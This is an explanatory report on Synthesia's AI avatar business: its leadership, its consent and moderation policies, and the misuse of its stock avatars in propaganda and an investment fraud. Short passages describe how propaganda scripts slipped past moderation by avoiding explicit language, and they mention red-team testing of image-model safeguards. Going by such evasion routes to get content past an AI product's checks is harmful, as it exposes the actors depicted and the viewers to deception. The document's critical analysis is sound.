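# Synthesia's leadership and its policy on deepfakes and consent

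## The company, its leaders and their principles

Synthesia is a London company that sells software for making videos with AI-generated presenters, which it calls avatars. A customer types a script, picks an avatar and a voice, and gets a video of the avatar speaking the script. Victor Riparbelli, Steffen Tjerrild and two professors, Lourdes Agapito and Matthias Niessner, founded the company in 2017, according to Synthesia's *Victor Riparbelli*, a short biography of the chief executive. Most of its customers are businesses, and they mostly make routine videos such as training courses, product explanations and messages from managers to staff.

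The same kind of software can make a real person appear to say something they never said. Synthesia says it has had rules against this since its founding. Riparbelli and Alexandru Voica, the head of corporate affairs and policy, explain those rules in public most often.

### From script to video, and who pays for it

Synthesia told Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that its service makes videos in minutes in a web browser, without a camera, microphone or studio. A voice model turns the script into speech, and a video model animates the avatar to match. In The TED AI Show's *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* (2024), Riparbelli said that animators traditionally wrote out instructions for how a face should move, while Synthesia's model learns the patterns from many examples of people moving. He thought a still frame was already very hard to tell from a photograph,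 but body language was harder to get right because viewers notice when a hand or an eyebrow moves out of time with the words.

By late 2026 customers could also make a video from a chat prompt with Syren, a tool described in Synthesia's *Introducing Syren*. The company also makes interactive avatars that hold live conversations. A TechCrunch journalist tried one that Synthesia had made from photographs and about two minutes of the journalist's voice. According to InternetUA's summary of the test, *У Нью-Йорку створили інтерактивний аватар журналіста* (2026), one model turns the visitor's speech into text, a language model composes a reply, a third model voices it and a fourth animates the face. Synthesia has its own voice and video models, but customers can choose alternatives from Google, OpenAI, ElevenLabs or Cartesia. The journalist's avatar would discuss only one article and steered personal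 questions back to it.

Before turning to corporate training, the founders offered video professionals a product that dubbed existing footage. Its best-known demonstration showed the footballer David Beckham delivering an advertisement in several languages. Riparbelli says customers liked the product but could have managed without it. The strongest demand came from outside the video industry, from trainers, marketing managers and sales staff whose emails and slide decks nobody read. They would accept a less polished video because their alternative was text. Lekhi (2025), writing for the investment research publisher Contrary Research, similarly argues that video is widespread in marketing but underdeveloped inside companies, partly because it takes so long to produce.

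This market has grown quickly, though Synthesia still loses money. Its revenue rose from $58.3 million in 2024 to $113.2 million in 2025, while its loss before tax widened from $59.2 million to $69.9 million, according to Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*. In January 2026, *Synthesia raises $200 million Series E at $4 billion valuation* (Voica, 2026) announced a funding round led by Google Ventures. The valuation had been a little over $2 billion a year earlier (UKTN, 2025). ShareCompare (2026) put annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, at more than $150 million.

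Customer numbers come from the company and its representatives. Sifted's *Alexandru Voica*, a conference biography, lists more than 65,000 customers, and Synthesia advertises more than 2 million users. In his funding announcement, Voica counts over 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, as customers, but he doesn't indicate how widely each one uses the product. The large contracts probably matter more to the company's policy than the totals. Ciarallo (2026), who runs the company's US communications, reported in *Synthesia accelerates global expansion as enterprise contracts triple* that Synthesia had three times as many contracts worth over $100,000 as a year earlier. Net revenue retention was above 140%, so existing customers as a group were paying over 40% more than before, even after cancellations. Ciarallo named SAP, Merck and Mondelez among the customers.

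### Riparbelli, Voica and the people behind them

Riparbelli came to AI video as a technology entrepreneur, while Agapito and Niessner brought the academic research. Riparbelli speaks for the company at conferences, in podcasts and in its funding announcements. Sloan (2024) reported in *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content* that, at a Fortune conference in London in April 2024, he described content moderation as an emerging area of focus for Synthesia. This is slightly at odds with the company's usual account, which is that it has moderated content from the beginning. Perhaps Synthesia had rules early on but invested seriously in enforcing them only after customers had used avatars in propaganda. Riparbelli told the TED AI Show that the company learns something from every video that gets past its checks.

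Voica studied electronics and computer science and worked in engineering for a few years before taking a communications job at a semiconductor company, he told ParlayMe founder January Barnes in an October 2024 interview that Maddyness republished. His later employers included Arm, Ocado, NetEase and Meta. At Synthesia he reports to the chief executive and handles media relations, public policy and major events. He draws on his time in social media when he argues for safeguards. He said in the same interview that social media companies rushed towards the benefits of their products and to some extent neglected the harms, and he wants AI companies to detect risks sooner.

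Outside the company, he advises MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, and start-ups such as FlowX.AI. He also co-chairs the security strand of AI for Growth, an initiative backed by Accenture and Founders Forum.

Voica is responsible for explaining Synthesia's safeguards to lawmakers, customers and journalists. His statements are therefore good evidence of what the company has committed to, but weaker evidence of how well the safeguards work. Since August 2026, an interactive avatar with his face and voice has answered general questions in the company's online newsroom, as Voica (2026) announced in *Say Hello to Synthesia's New AI Press Officer*. Reporters with more specific requests still have to send an email.

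Synthesia's *Our AI Governance Framework* makes policy, engineering and customer success staff jointly responsible for AI security, without naming an individual. In the interview that Maddyness republished, Voica told Barnes that Synthesia also employs human moderators, who work alongside automated filters. The company has a separate legal function. Its 2025 job advertisement, *Product Counsel*, was for a lawyer reporting to a Head of Product & Privacy Legal. A June 2026 advertisement, also titled *Product Counsel*, listed duties that included advising on AI, privacy and intellectual property and helping to build governance frameworks.

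Synthesia has an AI Futures Council for outside advice. Synthesia's *Our commitment* says the members include Henry Ajder, a specialist in deepfakes, and Cara Hunter, a Northern Ireland politician who has campaigned against non-consensual deepfakes. Synthesia describes the council as a space for collaboration and conversation, and does not mention any power to delay or block a product.

### Synthetic media, deepfakes and two kinds of avatar

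Synthetic media is any video, image, sound or text that a computer made wholly or partly, whatever the purpose. A deepfake is synthetic or altered media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A computer-made cartoon fox that reads out safety instructions is therefore synthetic media but not a deepfake.

Synthesia offers stock avatars, which are available to every customer, and custom avatars, which are each made for one customer. Many stock avatars show paid actors, and more recently Synthesia has generated some with AI. A custom avatar shows either a real person or an AI-generated likeness that the customer designed. To make a personal custom avatar, the user records a video on a webcam or smartphone and adds a clone of their own voice, according to SiliconANGLE's *Synthesia raises $200M at $4B valuation to build worker skills* (2026).

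Riparbelli said in 2024 that customers used stock and custom avatars about equally. Stock avatars suit the many people who dislike being on camera or are self-conscious about their accent, but a chief executive would look odd using an anonymous presenter to present next year's strategy. Riparbelli also said that people own the avatars made of them and can have them deleted.

The difference between stock and custom avatars matters for consent. An actor behind a stock avatar usually never meets the customers who write the scripts. Someone with a custom avatar may write every word themselves or leave the writing to colleagues.

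Much of this output counts as deepfakes under the definition above. An executive whose avatar delivers a speech in Japanese did not give that speech, and Voica did not say what his avatar tells a reporter. Journalists have used the word this way. TechCrunch called Synthesia the startup behind "that deep-fake David Beckham video" in a 2019 headline, and *Wired* and *Inc.* have used "deepfakes" in headlines for articles about such presenters.

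Synthesia reserves the word "deepfake" for abuse. *Our commitment* pairs deepfakes with impersonation and refers to the company's work on "non-consensual deepfake abuse". For its own products Synthesia prefers "avatars", and Riparbelli has also called them digital humans. In the company's usage, whether a clip is an avatar video or a deepfake depends on whether the person shown agreed to it. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what exactly the person agreed to, and it leaves open whether viewers know what they are watching. Riparbelli said that almost all customers introduce the avatar as an avatar, though he gave no figures.

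### From the 3Cs to the 3Rs

Consent was the first of Synthesia's founding principles, the 3Cs: consent, control and collaboration. Riparbelli said consent means that Synthesia never creates an avatar of anyone without that person's explicit agreement, a rule he called "a hard stop". Control means content moderation, including limits on some legal material. Collaboration covers work with regulators and industry bodies such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose guidelines on synthetic media Synthesia helped launch.

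Synthesia (2026) published Voica's account of a new framework on 5 June. The 3Rs are review, report and react.

- **Review** means assessing capabilities and uses by risk, before launch and again as threats change. Routine training material gets lighter treatment than content that might impersonate or manipulate someone.
- **Report** covers traceability and accountability. Synthesia is building what it calls a chain of provenance, so that it can tell who made a video and whether they were acting as an individual or under a company account.
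- **React** covers the detection of problems and the response to them, including the correction of moderation that was too strict. Voica places moderation at the point of creation under this heading.

Voica's main reason for the change is technical. Six years earlier, Synthesia developed most of its AI in-house and controlled it from research to production. The platform now also includes other companies' video and image models, so some of its safety and moderation properties come from those suppliers. Synthesia's rules for its own models do not automatically apply to theirs, and Voica concludes that checking vendors now matters as much as internal policy.

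Alexandru Voica also wants a framework that outsiders can audit. Synthesia is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and describes the 3Rs as the public expression of that system. Voica had made the general argument some months earlier in his essay "Audits, Not Essays". He repeated it in *Alexandru Voica* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, where he argued that AI companies should submit to rigorous third-party audits instead of publishing philosophical position papers. His remaining reason is that legal, procurement and security teams at large corporate customers will find the new framework easier to evaluate.

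Voica insists that the change is "not a retreat" and that Synthesia is not retiring the 3Cs. There is some support for this, since the company has told existing customers that their contractual commitments and moderation guarantees stay the same, and it still describes consent requirements for avatars as core.

Even so, the two lists differ in substance. Review and react together cover roughly what control did. The March 2026 version of Synthesia's *Our AI Governance Framework* still had a collaboration heading, which covered work with regulators and standards bodies. By August the heading was gone, and the outside work that Synthesia described under "Report" was with model providers. Consent has no obvious successor among the 3Rs. It appears further down in the August version as "Avatar consent", one of 32 policies, features and programmes that also include single sign-on and brand kits.

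This changes who is best placed to hold Synthesia to its principles, though it does not loosen any particular rule on consent. Synthesia must get consent from the person whose likeness it uses, and that person can tell whether they gave it. Review, report and react are internal procedures, which auditors and corporate buyers can inspect but an actor or a stranger generally cannot.

Accountability has also become less clear. Voica writes that when a capability comes from an outside model, Synthesia, the customer and the model's developer must share responsibility. *Our commitment* adds that Synthesia remains accountable for "enterprise outcomes" on its platform. The statements are compatible, but neither explains what someone outside those three groups could expect if a video harmed them.

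### The commercial case for safeguards

Synthesia is open about its commercial interest in responsible AI governance. Ciarallo calls it central to what the company offers large organisations. Synthesia's *Translating responsible AI principles into practice with our new AI Governance Portal* explains that customers' legal, privacy and compliance teams increasingly take part in buying decisions and want evidence.

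Voica acknowledged on the podcast that the safeguards had lost Synthesia some business, but argued that trust is essential to compete for large customers. As an example, Riparbelli said the company gives up some "virality" by refusing to make satirical videos of celebrities without their consent. He also wondered whether strict rules might slow Synthesia's growth and leave room for less careful competitors.

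Neither of them gave a figure for the loss. It may be modest, since celebrity satire belongs to a consumer market that Synthesia had largely decided not to pursue, and the customers it wants most are the ones likely to ask for strict controls. The company therefore has a practical reason to keep its safeguards even when they are inconvenient. But a customer's procurement team mainly wants to know whether its own data, staff and brand are safe. Its interests overlap only partly with those of an actor whose face every subscriber can use, or of a public figure who has never dealt with Synthesia.

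## Consent: who gives it, and to what

Someone whose face ends up in Synthesia's software may have given up to three separate permissions. They may have let the company copy their face or voice. They may have approved a particular use of the copy, such as a video with a given script. They may also have let the company train its general models on footage of them, which need not produce a recognisable copy of anyone. An actor might license an avatar for safety training but refuse to let it praise a military ruler.

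Synthesia is strictest about copying people. Its *AI Governance Practices* applies Riparbelli's "hard stop" on unapproved copies to both faces and voices, and to both stock and custom avatars. Its rules on later use are looser. People who make their own avatars can choose which colleagues have access, but Synthesia does not ask them to approve each script. Paid actors rely on a contract, a list of banned uses and the option to leave. Synthesia promises not to use customers' material for pre-training, when a model learns how people in general move and speak. It pays some actors to perform for its models, but the training footage also includes other people.

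### Checking that a person agrees

By June 2025, some 150,000 people had made avatars of themselves, according to Wikipedia's *Synthesia (company)*. The quickest method now needs only one photo. Synthesia's *Create an Avatar*, *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* and *Privacy Policy* together describe five steps:

1. The person uploads a photo or takes one with a webcam. It must show one real human being with a recognisable face. They can add a voice sample if they want the avatar to sound like them.
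2. Synthesia asks for permission to process biometric data, meaning measurements of the face and voice. Anyone who refuses can still order a Studio Avatar, which requires filming on a green screen and comes with a manual check.
3. The person records a consent video. They read out a passcode and state that they understand that Synthesia will turn their likeness into a digital avatar, and that the avatar can generate videos. Synthesia accepts only a live recording, even from people who upload older footage for the avatar itself.
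4. Software compares the face and voice in the consent video with the material from the first step, and looks for tampering or a replayed clip. This usually takes a few minutes. Synthesia then destroys the biometric data that it extracted for the comparison.
5. Synthesia rejects the submission if the faces differ, if a second person's presence makes it unclear who is agreeing, or if the speaker seems confused or coerced.

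This is a serious obstacle for anyone who has found a stranger's photo online and wants to make it talk. The passcode also makes an old recording of the victim much less useful. A skilled impostor might still try to fake the live video, and Synthesia gives no error rate for its checks.

The procedure is less reassuring at work, where the person asking for the avatar may be the subject's manager. A reviewer may notice visible distress in a consent video, but not an employee's private worry that refusing would look uncooperative. On Enterprise plans, staff can email a colleague a recording link that expires after seven days, and the finished avatar goes to the requester's account. The requester keeps it unless the colleague later opens an account with the same email address. Synthesia then recognises the colleague as the rightful owner and moves the avatar to the new account, and the requester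 loses access.

Employers also carry much of the legal responsibility. Synthesia generally treats the customer as the "controller" of the photo or footage, the data protection term for the party that decides why and how to process it. The customer must therefore find a legal basis for making the avatar. Synthesia sets the legal basis only for the verification recording, relying on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse and also asking for explicit consent. An employee who objects to the avatar itself may have to raise it with their employer.

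### Later uses, and how to withdraw

The spoken statement covers videos in general, including much that the subject never did on camera, because customers can give a photo-based avatar new clothes and surroundings and generate short clips of it performing actions. According to Synthesia's *Avatars*, owners can limit this to some extent. They can share a single outfit, or share the underlying "Person" and let colleagues design new outfits for it. Owners share their cloned voices separately.

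Synthesia contradicts itself on whether photo-based avatars can be shared. *Personal Avatars from photo* limits their use to the person who created them, whereas the sharing instructions explicitly include them. One of the two pages is probably out of date, but anyone deciding whether to record a consent video would want to know which.

In *Avatar Policy Foundation*, a guide for customers, Diaz-Gomes recommends that organisations appoint an approver to review content before release. This would come close to consent for each use if the approver were the person shown or consulted them, but Synthesia leaves that choice to the customer.

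To withdraw consent, an avatar's owner opens the sharing menu and removes individual colleagues or the whole workspace. Owners can delete a personal avatar themselves, but must email support to delete a Studio Avatar. Permanent removal can take up to 90 days, according to Diaz-Gomes in *What is the time frame for complete deletion of an avatar?* Finished videos still contain the avatar unless colleagues replace it in each one, generate the video again and republish it, so withdrawal mostly prevents the avatar from being used with new scripts.

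Leaving a job does not count as withdrawing consent either. According to Diaz-Gomes's guide, colleagues can keep making new videos with a shared avatar after its owner has left, unless the owner removes their access. Administrators can ask Synthesia to transfer ownership of an avatar that the departing employee never shared. The guide limits deletion to the owner in one passage but gives administrators control over deletion in another. Riparbelli's assurance that people own their avatars is therefore most dependable for those who still have an account and use it to manage their avatars.

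### Voica's argument against cloning without consent

Voica (2024) made the ethical case for rules of this kind in *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent*, a March 2024 opinion article for Fortune. He had seen a language-learning app's advertisements, in which real people seemed to speak fluent French or Chinese after a few weeks' study. Someone had cloned their likenesses, apparently without their knowledge. He also described how someone had used the YouTube videos of Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student, to create a "Russian" woman who praised Russia's army on Chinese social media.

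He argues first from autonomy, saying that people have a right to control their own image, voice and personal data, so a company that clones them without asking makes a decision that should be theirs. Damage to reputations and the use of clones in scams make this worse.

Voica believed that one Chinese platform was behind both cases. He wrote that it had no measures against unauthorised cloning and no obvious way for people to have their likeness removed. He thought that pursuing those who abuse such tools was not enough, and that governments should also stop video and voice cloning companies from releasing products that make deepfakes of people without their consent.

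Permission must also be informed. Voica tentatively suggests requiring companies to display labels that explain how they will use a likeness, where they will store it and for how long. He concedes that many people would only glance at the labels, but argues that where a likeness is stored matters because victims in some countries have no real recourse. Finally, he wants people to be able to opt out of having their likeness used online, especially if they have no control over its use.

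Synthesia's identity check meets the demand about cloning, and the company lets people delete their avatars. It does less well on labels, because the required consent statement mentions avatars and videos but not storage or duration. A person has to read the privacy policy to learn that Synthesia keeps the biometric data behind an avatar for as long as the avatar is available, unless the customer instructs otherwise.

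A larger problem is that Voica's argument supports more than the ban he proposes. Loiek told him that making her image "say statements I would never condone" violated her autonomy. Her complaint would be just as strong if she had once agreed to be copied, so it also supports a right over how the copy is later used, which the ban doesn't cover. Voica could reply that nobody can run a library of stock avatars if actors must approve every script, and that contracts and moderation are a workable substitute. That is a reasonable position, but it leaves actors dependent on moderation to block uses they didn't agree to.

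Voica also leaves out satire. Riparbelli is willing for his own company to forgo unauthorised celebrity parodies, but a legal ban would stop everyone from making them, including people with good reasons to mock the powerful.

### The actors behind the stock avatars

In October 2024 the Guardian reported that it had traced several people who had modelled for Synthesia and whose avatars had appeared in political propaganda. All of them had agreed to let Synthesia copy their likenesses, but they objected to how customers had used the avatars.

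Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, signed a three-year contract for 4,600 euros, according to AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025). He was sleeping on a friend's sofa and needed the money. His avatar was later used to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in Burkina Faso in a coup.

The Guardian showed Mark Torres, a creative director in London, a clip of his own face promoting military rule. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup*, titled after his reaction, quotes him as saying he had "never felt so violated and vulnerable". He worried that his avatar could be saying anything.

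Synthesia approached the actor Dan Dewhirst in 2022, when work was scarce, and assured actors that nobody would misuse their likenesses, according to International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm*. His avatar later appeared in videos supporting Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela, speaking with an American accent and playing down the country's economic troubles. UKTN's *UK startup's generative AI tools used for Venezuelan propaganda* (2023) describes the videos as coming from a supposed news channel called House of News, whose presenters also celebrated a tourism boom. Dewhirst said that the episode had badly affected his mental health and that he might have lost clients. In a statement issued through Equity, the actors' union, he asked for "cast iron safeguards" across the industry.

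A Synthesia spokesperson told the Guardian that the company explains its terms, technology and safeguards to actors at the start of a collaboration. The spokesperson added that its systems might not be perfect but that the founders were committed to improving them. Voica was more specific the following spring, telling AFP that a few videos had got through partly because Synthesia's enforcement had a gap for polarising but factually accurate material, exaggerated claims and propaganda.

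Voica's explanation is candid, but it weakens the spokesperson's defence. The actors could not inspect future scripts, so they had to rely on what the company told them about its safeguards. If those safeguards did not reliably catch propaganda, the actors had agreed to a riskier arrangement than they probably realised. A signature is good evidence that Synthesia had permission to make the avatars, but much weaker evidence that Yeates, Torres or Dewhirst accepted the risk of endorsing a government.

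Synthesia's terms still compare well with some others in the industry. Adam Coy, a New York actor, told AFP that he had given a different company, MCM, a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000 (about 885 euros). Yeates's fee works out at roughly 1,530 euros a year. Coy's contract excluded only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so it did not rule out his avatar claiming to come from the future and predicting disasters. Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, warned in the same report against contracts that grant broad, perpetual and irrevocable rights. Synthesia's three-year licence, with its right to leave, is neither perpetual nor irrevocable.

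### What Synthesia has offered actors since

Voica (2025), in *Synthesia launches talent experience program*, announced a programme for selected actors five months after the Guardian's report. It lets them give feedback and gives them some involvement in decisions, though he did not describe any power to veto a use. Synthesia also grants them options from a $1 million pool of company shares, and the options vest monthly over up to four years. The company was valued at a little over $2 billion at the time, so the pool was about 0.05% of the business.

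Synthesia chooses the recipients from actors whose avatars have been popular with customers or have featured in its marketing. Most actors still receive a flat fee for three years. The options reward commercial success, and Voica announced no payment for people whose avatars had appeared in propaganda. Clare Wilson, a director at Gingersnap Models, welcomed the programme and said that Synthesia had created work that would not otherwise exist. Her agency also benefits from that work because it supplies Synthesia with actors.

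The right to opt out probably helps an unhappy actor more. Voica says that actors can leave at any time, and that Synthesia then deletes their stock avatars so customers can't use them in new videos. He does not promise to recall old videos, so opting out would protect someone in Torres's position from new propaganda clips but would not remove the one already online.

Restrictions on customers also give actors some protection. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits customers from using stock avatars in paid social media advertising, news broadcasts and political campaigns without Synthesia's written consent. Under the published rule, Synthesia therefore makes the decision on the actor's behalf, but Voica's 2025 announcement mentions "a separate and additional release" for broadcast, which suggests that actors may sometimes have a say. For the same uses of a custom avatar, the customer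 needs "appropriate consent from the individual".

Another exception, which is harder to defend, lets customers on enterprise plans use a stock avatar in a way that would make viewers think the actor personally holds an opinion or has a medical condition. The policy forbids this for other customers. Synthesia may have had workplace role-play in mind, since it separately protects clearly labelled training scenarios. But the exception covers more than role-play, and an actor who read it closely might reasonably ask Synthesia to narrow it.

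### Footage for training

Most of the people who help train a video model will never see an avatar of themselves. In 2023 Synthesia began a research project in which it paid thousands of actors and studied their performances in studios around the world, so these actors at least dealt with the company directly. In *Partnering with Shutterstock to accelerate our AI research efforts* (2025), Synthesia announced that it would also use Shutterstock's stock video library to pre-train EXPRESS-2, the model for its next generation of avatars.

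Engadget's *Shutterstock licenses its video library to AI corporate video company* (2025) reported that the agreement was a research licence, which Synthesia could extend to commercial use, and that the companies did not disclose the price. Synthesia's researchers wanted high-quality footage of people at work, including cinematic clips of professional tasks and of colleagues interacting. The company has since put EXPRESS-2 into its product, but did not specify in its announcement whether it would train the released version on Shutterstock's footage.

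Synthesia described its agreement with the library and did not mention asking the people in the clips. Any permission they gave presumably went to the filmmaker or to Shutterstock, possibly before anyone thought of training an avatar model. A licence from the owner of a video is not the same as consent from the person in it, although contacting everyone in a large archive would be impractical. The model is also supposed to learn general patterns of movement, which is less intrusive than reproducing a particular face.

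Synthesia names one more source of training data, "performances made public", without explaining whether this means openly licensed recordings or anything people can watch online. It keeps the details of its data sets confidential unless the law requires disclosure. A performer who wanted to object would first have to find out that Synthesia had used their work.

Customers are in a stronger position, because Synthesia says it fine-tunes models on their material only on the customer's written instruction, mainly to make a particular avatar resemble its subject. Synthesia's *User Terms of Service* are less precise. They say that people's samples help "fine tune and improve our models" to produce an accurate representation of the person. That purpose limits the phrase somewhat, but the terms would be clearer if they distinguished improving someone's own avatar from improving the product for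 everyone else.

### Generated faces, celebrities and the dead

An AI model invents the faces of some stock avatars and of the likenesses that customers design, so there is no human subject to record a consent video. (Synthesia's help page on avatars still describes the stock library as footage of real, consenting actors.) The risk is that a customer designs a "new" face that looks just like a real person.

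Synthesia relies on other companies' image models to generate these faces. Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, acknowledged on 1 April that it is "increasingly dependent" on those companies' checks to block non-consensual likenesses. Synthesia adds its own controls and has run red-team exercises, in which testers try to get round the safeguards. Relying on the model's developer makes technical sense, because the developer can stop a request before any image exists. But such filters probably work best for famous people, whose names and faces a developer can anticipate, and are unlikely to recognise a customer's former partner or a local teacher. Generated faces do not require the live recording, which protects private individuals well.

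Voica also says that custom avatars follow "a more relaxed set of rules" than stock avatars because a specific user created the likeness. This is a good reason when users depict themselves, but a poor one when they design a face, because any real person who resembles it has not consented. That person can report the video under Synthesia's Content Integrity Policy, but only if they find it.

Synthesia still bans avatars of celebrities, public figures and dead people, according to Voica's statement. The ban on avatars of the dead follows from the live recording, which nobody else can make for them. It also means Synthesia doesn't have to judge whether relatives or an estate may consent instead. It doesn't settle what happens when someone makes an avatar and then dies, because avatars stay in a company's workspace until somebody deletes them. Synthesia's *Platform integrity* prohibits using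 any avatar to impersonate a person "alive or deceased", which might cover some of these cases.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to a public figure who wants an avatar. Read literally, it does. Voica makes no exception for consent, and Synthesia tells users not to upload photos of celebrities and treats attempts to depict "public figures, celebrities, or executives" as a red flag. Yet the company also recommends its avatar requests to customers who want to use their executives' likenesses. The head of a large listed company is a public figure by most definitions, as is David Beckham, to whom Synthesia owed much of its early reputation.

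Reviewers probably treat fame as a warning sign of impersonation and make exceptions for people who can prove who they are. If so, Synthesia should write the exception down. A flat ban is easier to enforce, and famous people are obvious targets for impostors because so much footage of them exists. But banning even willing celebrities would be hard to reconcile with Voica's case for consent, which rests on people's right to decide what happens to their own image.

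## Control: what avatars may say, and who checks

Someone who agrees to become an avatar can't foresee every script, so they rely on Synthesia to limit what customers can make the avatar say. The company checks scripts before it generates a video, which it calls moderation at the point of creation. Synthesia's *Preparing for the global elections cycle of 2024 and beyond* (2024) points out that social media companies usually review a video after someone has posted it, and by then it may have spread widely.

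Riparbelli has contrasted this approach with Word and PowerPoint, where people can write whatever they like. At the Fortune conference that Sloan covered, he said "bad people" would certainly use technology like Synthesia's "to do bad things". Unlike a slide, an avatar also shows a person who seems to vouch for the words.

Sam Gregory, of the human rights group WITNESS, thinks the rules may be sensible, though stricter than he might want. His ambivalence is understandable, because a rule that stops a military government's supporters from making political videos also stops its opponents.

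### How Synthesia checks a script

Software checks each script against Synthesia's policies before the video model generates any video. According to Voica (2026), in *Why we're partnering with Cinder*, the company trained classifiers on its own past decisions to sort scripts into acceptable and unacceptable. Customers get a real-time warning if a script might break a rule. Human moderators work around the clock on cases that need judgement.

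Many of those cases depend on the customer's purpose. In *Navigating the complexities of content moderation*, Voica (2024) gives the example of a video about blockchain, which might be a lesson or part of a scheme to push up the price of a cryptocurrency. In *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report*, Voica (2025) acknowledges that even a workplace safety video can trigger the rules on news if it mentions reports of bad weather near the warehouse.

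When Synthesia rejects a video, it gives a reason, and the customer can appeal for a second review. In 2024 it answered appeals within 48 hours. Customers who repeatedly break the rules can lose their accounts, and Synthesia does not refund money spent on harmful content.

A moderator who reads the script before the customer posts the video can't know where it will appear or whether viewers will mistake the presenter for a journalist.

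### Propaganda and a fake chief executive

The first recorded misuse was in Mali in December 2021, but a case about a year later led Synthesia to change its rules. Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found two videos from a supposed broadcaster called Wolf News. A pro-China network was promoting them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. One attacked the US government's record on gun violence, and the other urged China and the United States to cooperate on the world economy.

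Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* reports that its analysts first took the Wolf News presenters for paid actors. A reverse image search then turned up the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one in which the man introduced himself as an avatar. Both faces were in Synthesia's public catalogue. None of the Wolf News videos Graphika found had more than 300 views.

Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported that Riparbelli said the videos violated Synthesia's terms of service and called on policymakers to set rules for this kind of content. When he saw one of the clips, he also said it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation". He may well have been right, but Synthesia's website at the time ruled out political content, whether true or false, and promised to screen everything. A moderator could see that a video about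 US gun policy was political without checking any facts.

In January 2023, two more videos showed supposed Americans urging people in Burkina Faso to support Ibrahim Traoré's military government. People shared the videos on WhatsApp, Facebook and Twitter, and their total reach is unknown. They were among the videos that later distressed the actors behind the avatars. Synthesia banned the user but would not identify them.

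Riparbelli told Vice (*Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup*, 2023) that the scripts avoided explicit language and required "deep contextual understanding of the subject matter". This explains why a moderator might struggle to judge whether the scripts were misleading, but not why nobody noticed that they were political, since they included the slogan "Homeland or death" and a call to "support the authorities of the transition". Vice also found a video on Synthesia's YouTube account in which one of the same avatars said that moderation made it "impossible to spread misinformation".

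The Venezuelan videos reached far more people. In February 2023, clips from the fictitious House of News appeared as YouTube advertisements, spread on TikTok and then ran on the state broadcaster VTV, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023). Misbar's *The Dark Side of AI Propaganda in Venezuela* (2023) reported nearly 716,000 views in total. Synthesia banned the customer once it learned of the videos and reported the channel to YouTube, which took it down. In an AFP report published by The Star as *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), Synthesia spokeswoman Laura Morelli said the company would ban anyone "pretending to be a journalist".

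President Maduro mocked the suggestion that his government was responsible. In *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023), the investigations company Nisos traced the channel to a probable creator with links to government contractors, but found no direct tie to the government. Nisos also judged that the campaign had little influence. This is compatible with the high view count, since advertising can show a video to people who pay little attention to it. Still, VTV showed the clips to its own audience, and Synthesia had no way to recall them.

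Money was the motive in a California case that April. Maxpread Technologies promised investors at least 0.6% a day from AI cryptocurrency trading and paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Its supposed chief executive was an AI-generated avatar reading a script, according to the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *DFPI Launches Sweep of Investment Fraud Claiming Ties to Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Wired* linked the avatar to Synthesia. The regulator ordered Maxpread and four other schemes to stop. One of the others had hired a human actor to play its chief executive, so the fraud didn't require an avatar, but a subscription that started at about $30 a month was probably cheaper and less risky than hiring an accomplice.

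### From judging truth to restricting topics

After Graphika's findings, Synthesia banned political content with stock avatars and limited news-like content to enterprise accounts. Voica explained the restrictions to GZERO Media (2024): "We're not a marketplace of ideas." He argued that a company that sells software for work doesn't need philosophical debates about what counts as misinformation. By then, only news organisations with an enterprise subscription could make news videos.

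This was a sensible response to the failures of 2022 and 2023, because moderators can recognise a news bulletin more reliably than they can check its claims, such as whether Venezuela's tourist trade is booming. But it also affects customers with accurate material. In one outside test, Synthesia rejected a factually correct video about current affairs and cited its misinformation policy. Voica conceded that the rejection message should have given the real reason, which was the combination of news and a stock avatar.

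Synthesia also hired more people. It had four moderators in February 2023, and about a tenth of its 230 staff later worked in trust and safety. That team writes policies and builds tools as well as reviewing videos.

In March 2024, ahead of elections in many countries, Synthesia announced further measures. It put a visible watermark on videos from its free plan, planned closer checks on the people opening free and cheaper accounts, and tested provenance data (C2PA), which records how a file was made. Owners of custom avatars could still use them to express political opinions.

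Seven months later, Synthesia narrowed that permission. *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* (Voica, 2024) announced that only enterprise customers with a custom avatar could make political content, and that Synthesia would review all of it.

The detailed rules separate what any avatar may say, what only some customers' avatars may say and what no avatar may say. Diaz-Gomes writes in *Disagreeable Content* that a stock avatar can describe historical political events without interpreting them. Enterprise customers with a custom avatar can also report current events, campaign for a candidate or make political satire. Enterprise customers can use stock avatars for internal news, such as a new hire, and for general information about investments.

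Synthesia bars all customers from making fake news, divisive propaganda or videos that undermine elections, and from having avatars promise guaranteed profits from a fraudulent investment. These rules would have barred House of News and Maxpread on several grounds if Synthesia had enforced them in early 2023.

The Acceptable Use Policy still lets Synthesia make written exceptions for stock avatars, but it contains no criteria for granting them.

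### Who is speaking?

Voica gave two reasons for the October 2024 rule. He said that Synthesia verifies the identity of its enterprise customers, so it knows who is behind a political video, and that a custom avatar helps viewers by "clearly identifying the organization or individual behind the message".

The first reason still holds, and it probably deters people who want to stay anonymous. The second was always weaker. Most voters can identify a party leader from an avatar, but not an unknown employee, and no one can tell from a face alone which organisation paid for a video.

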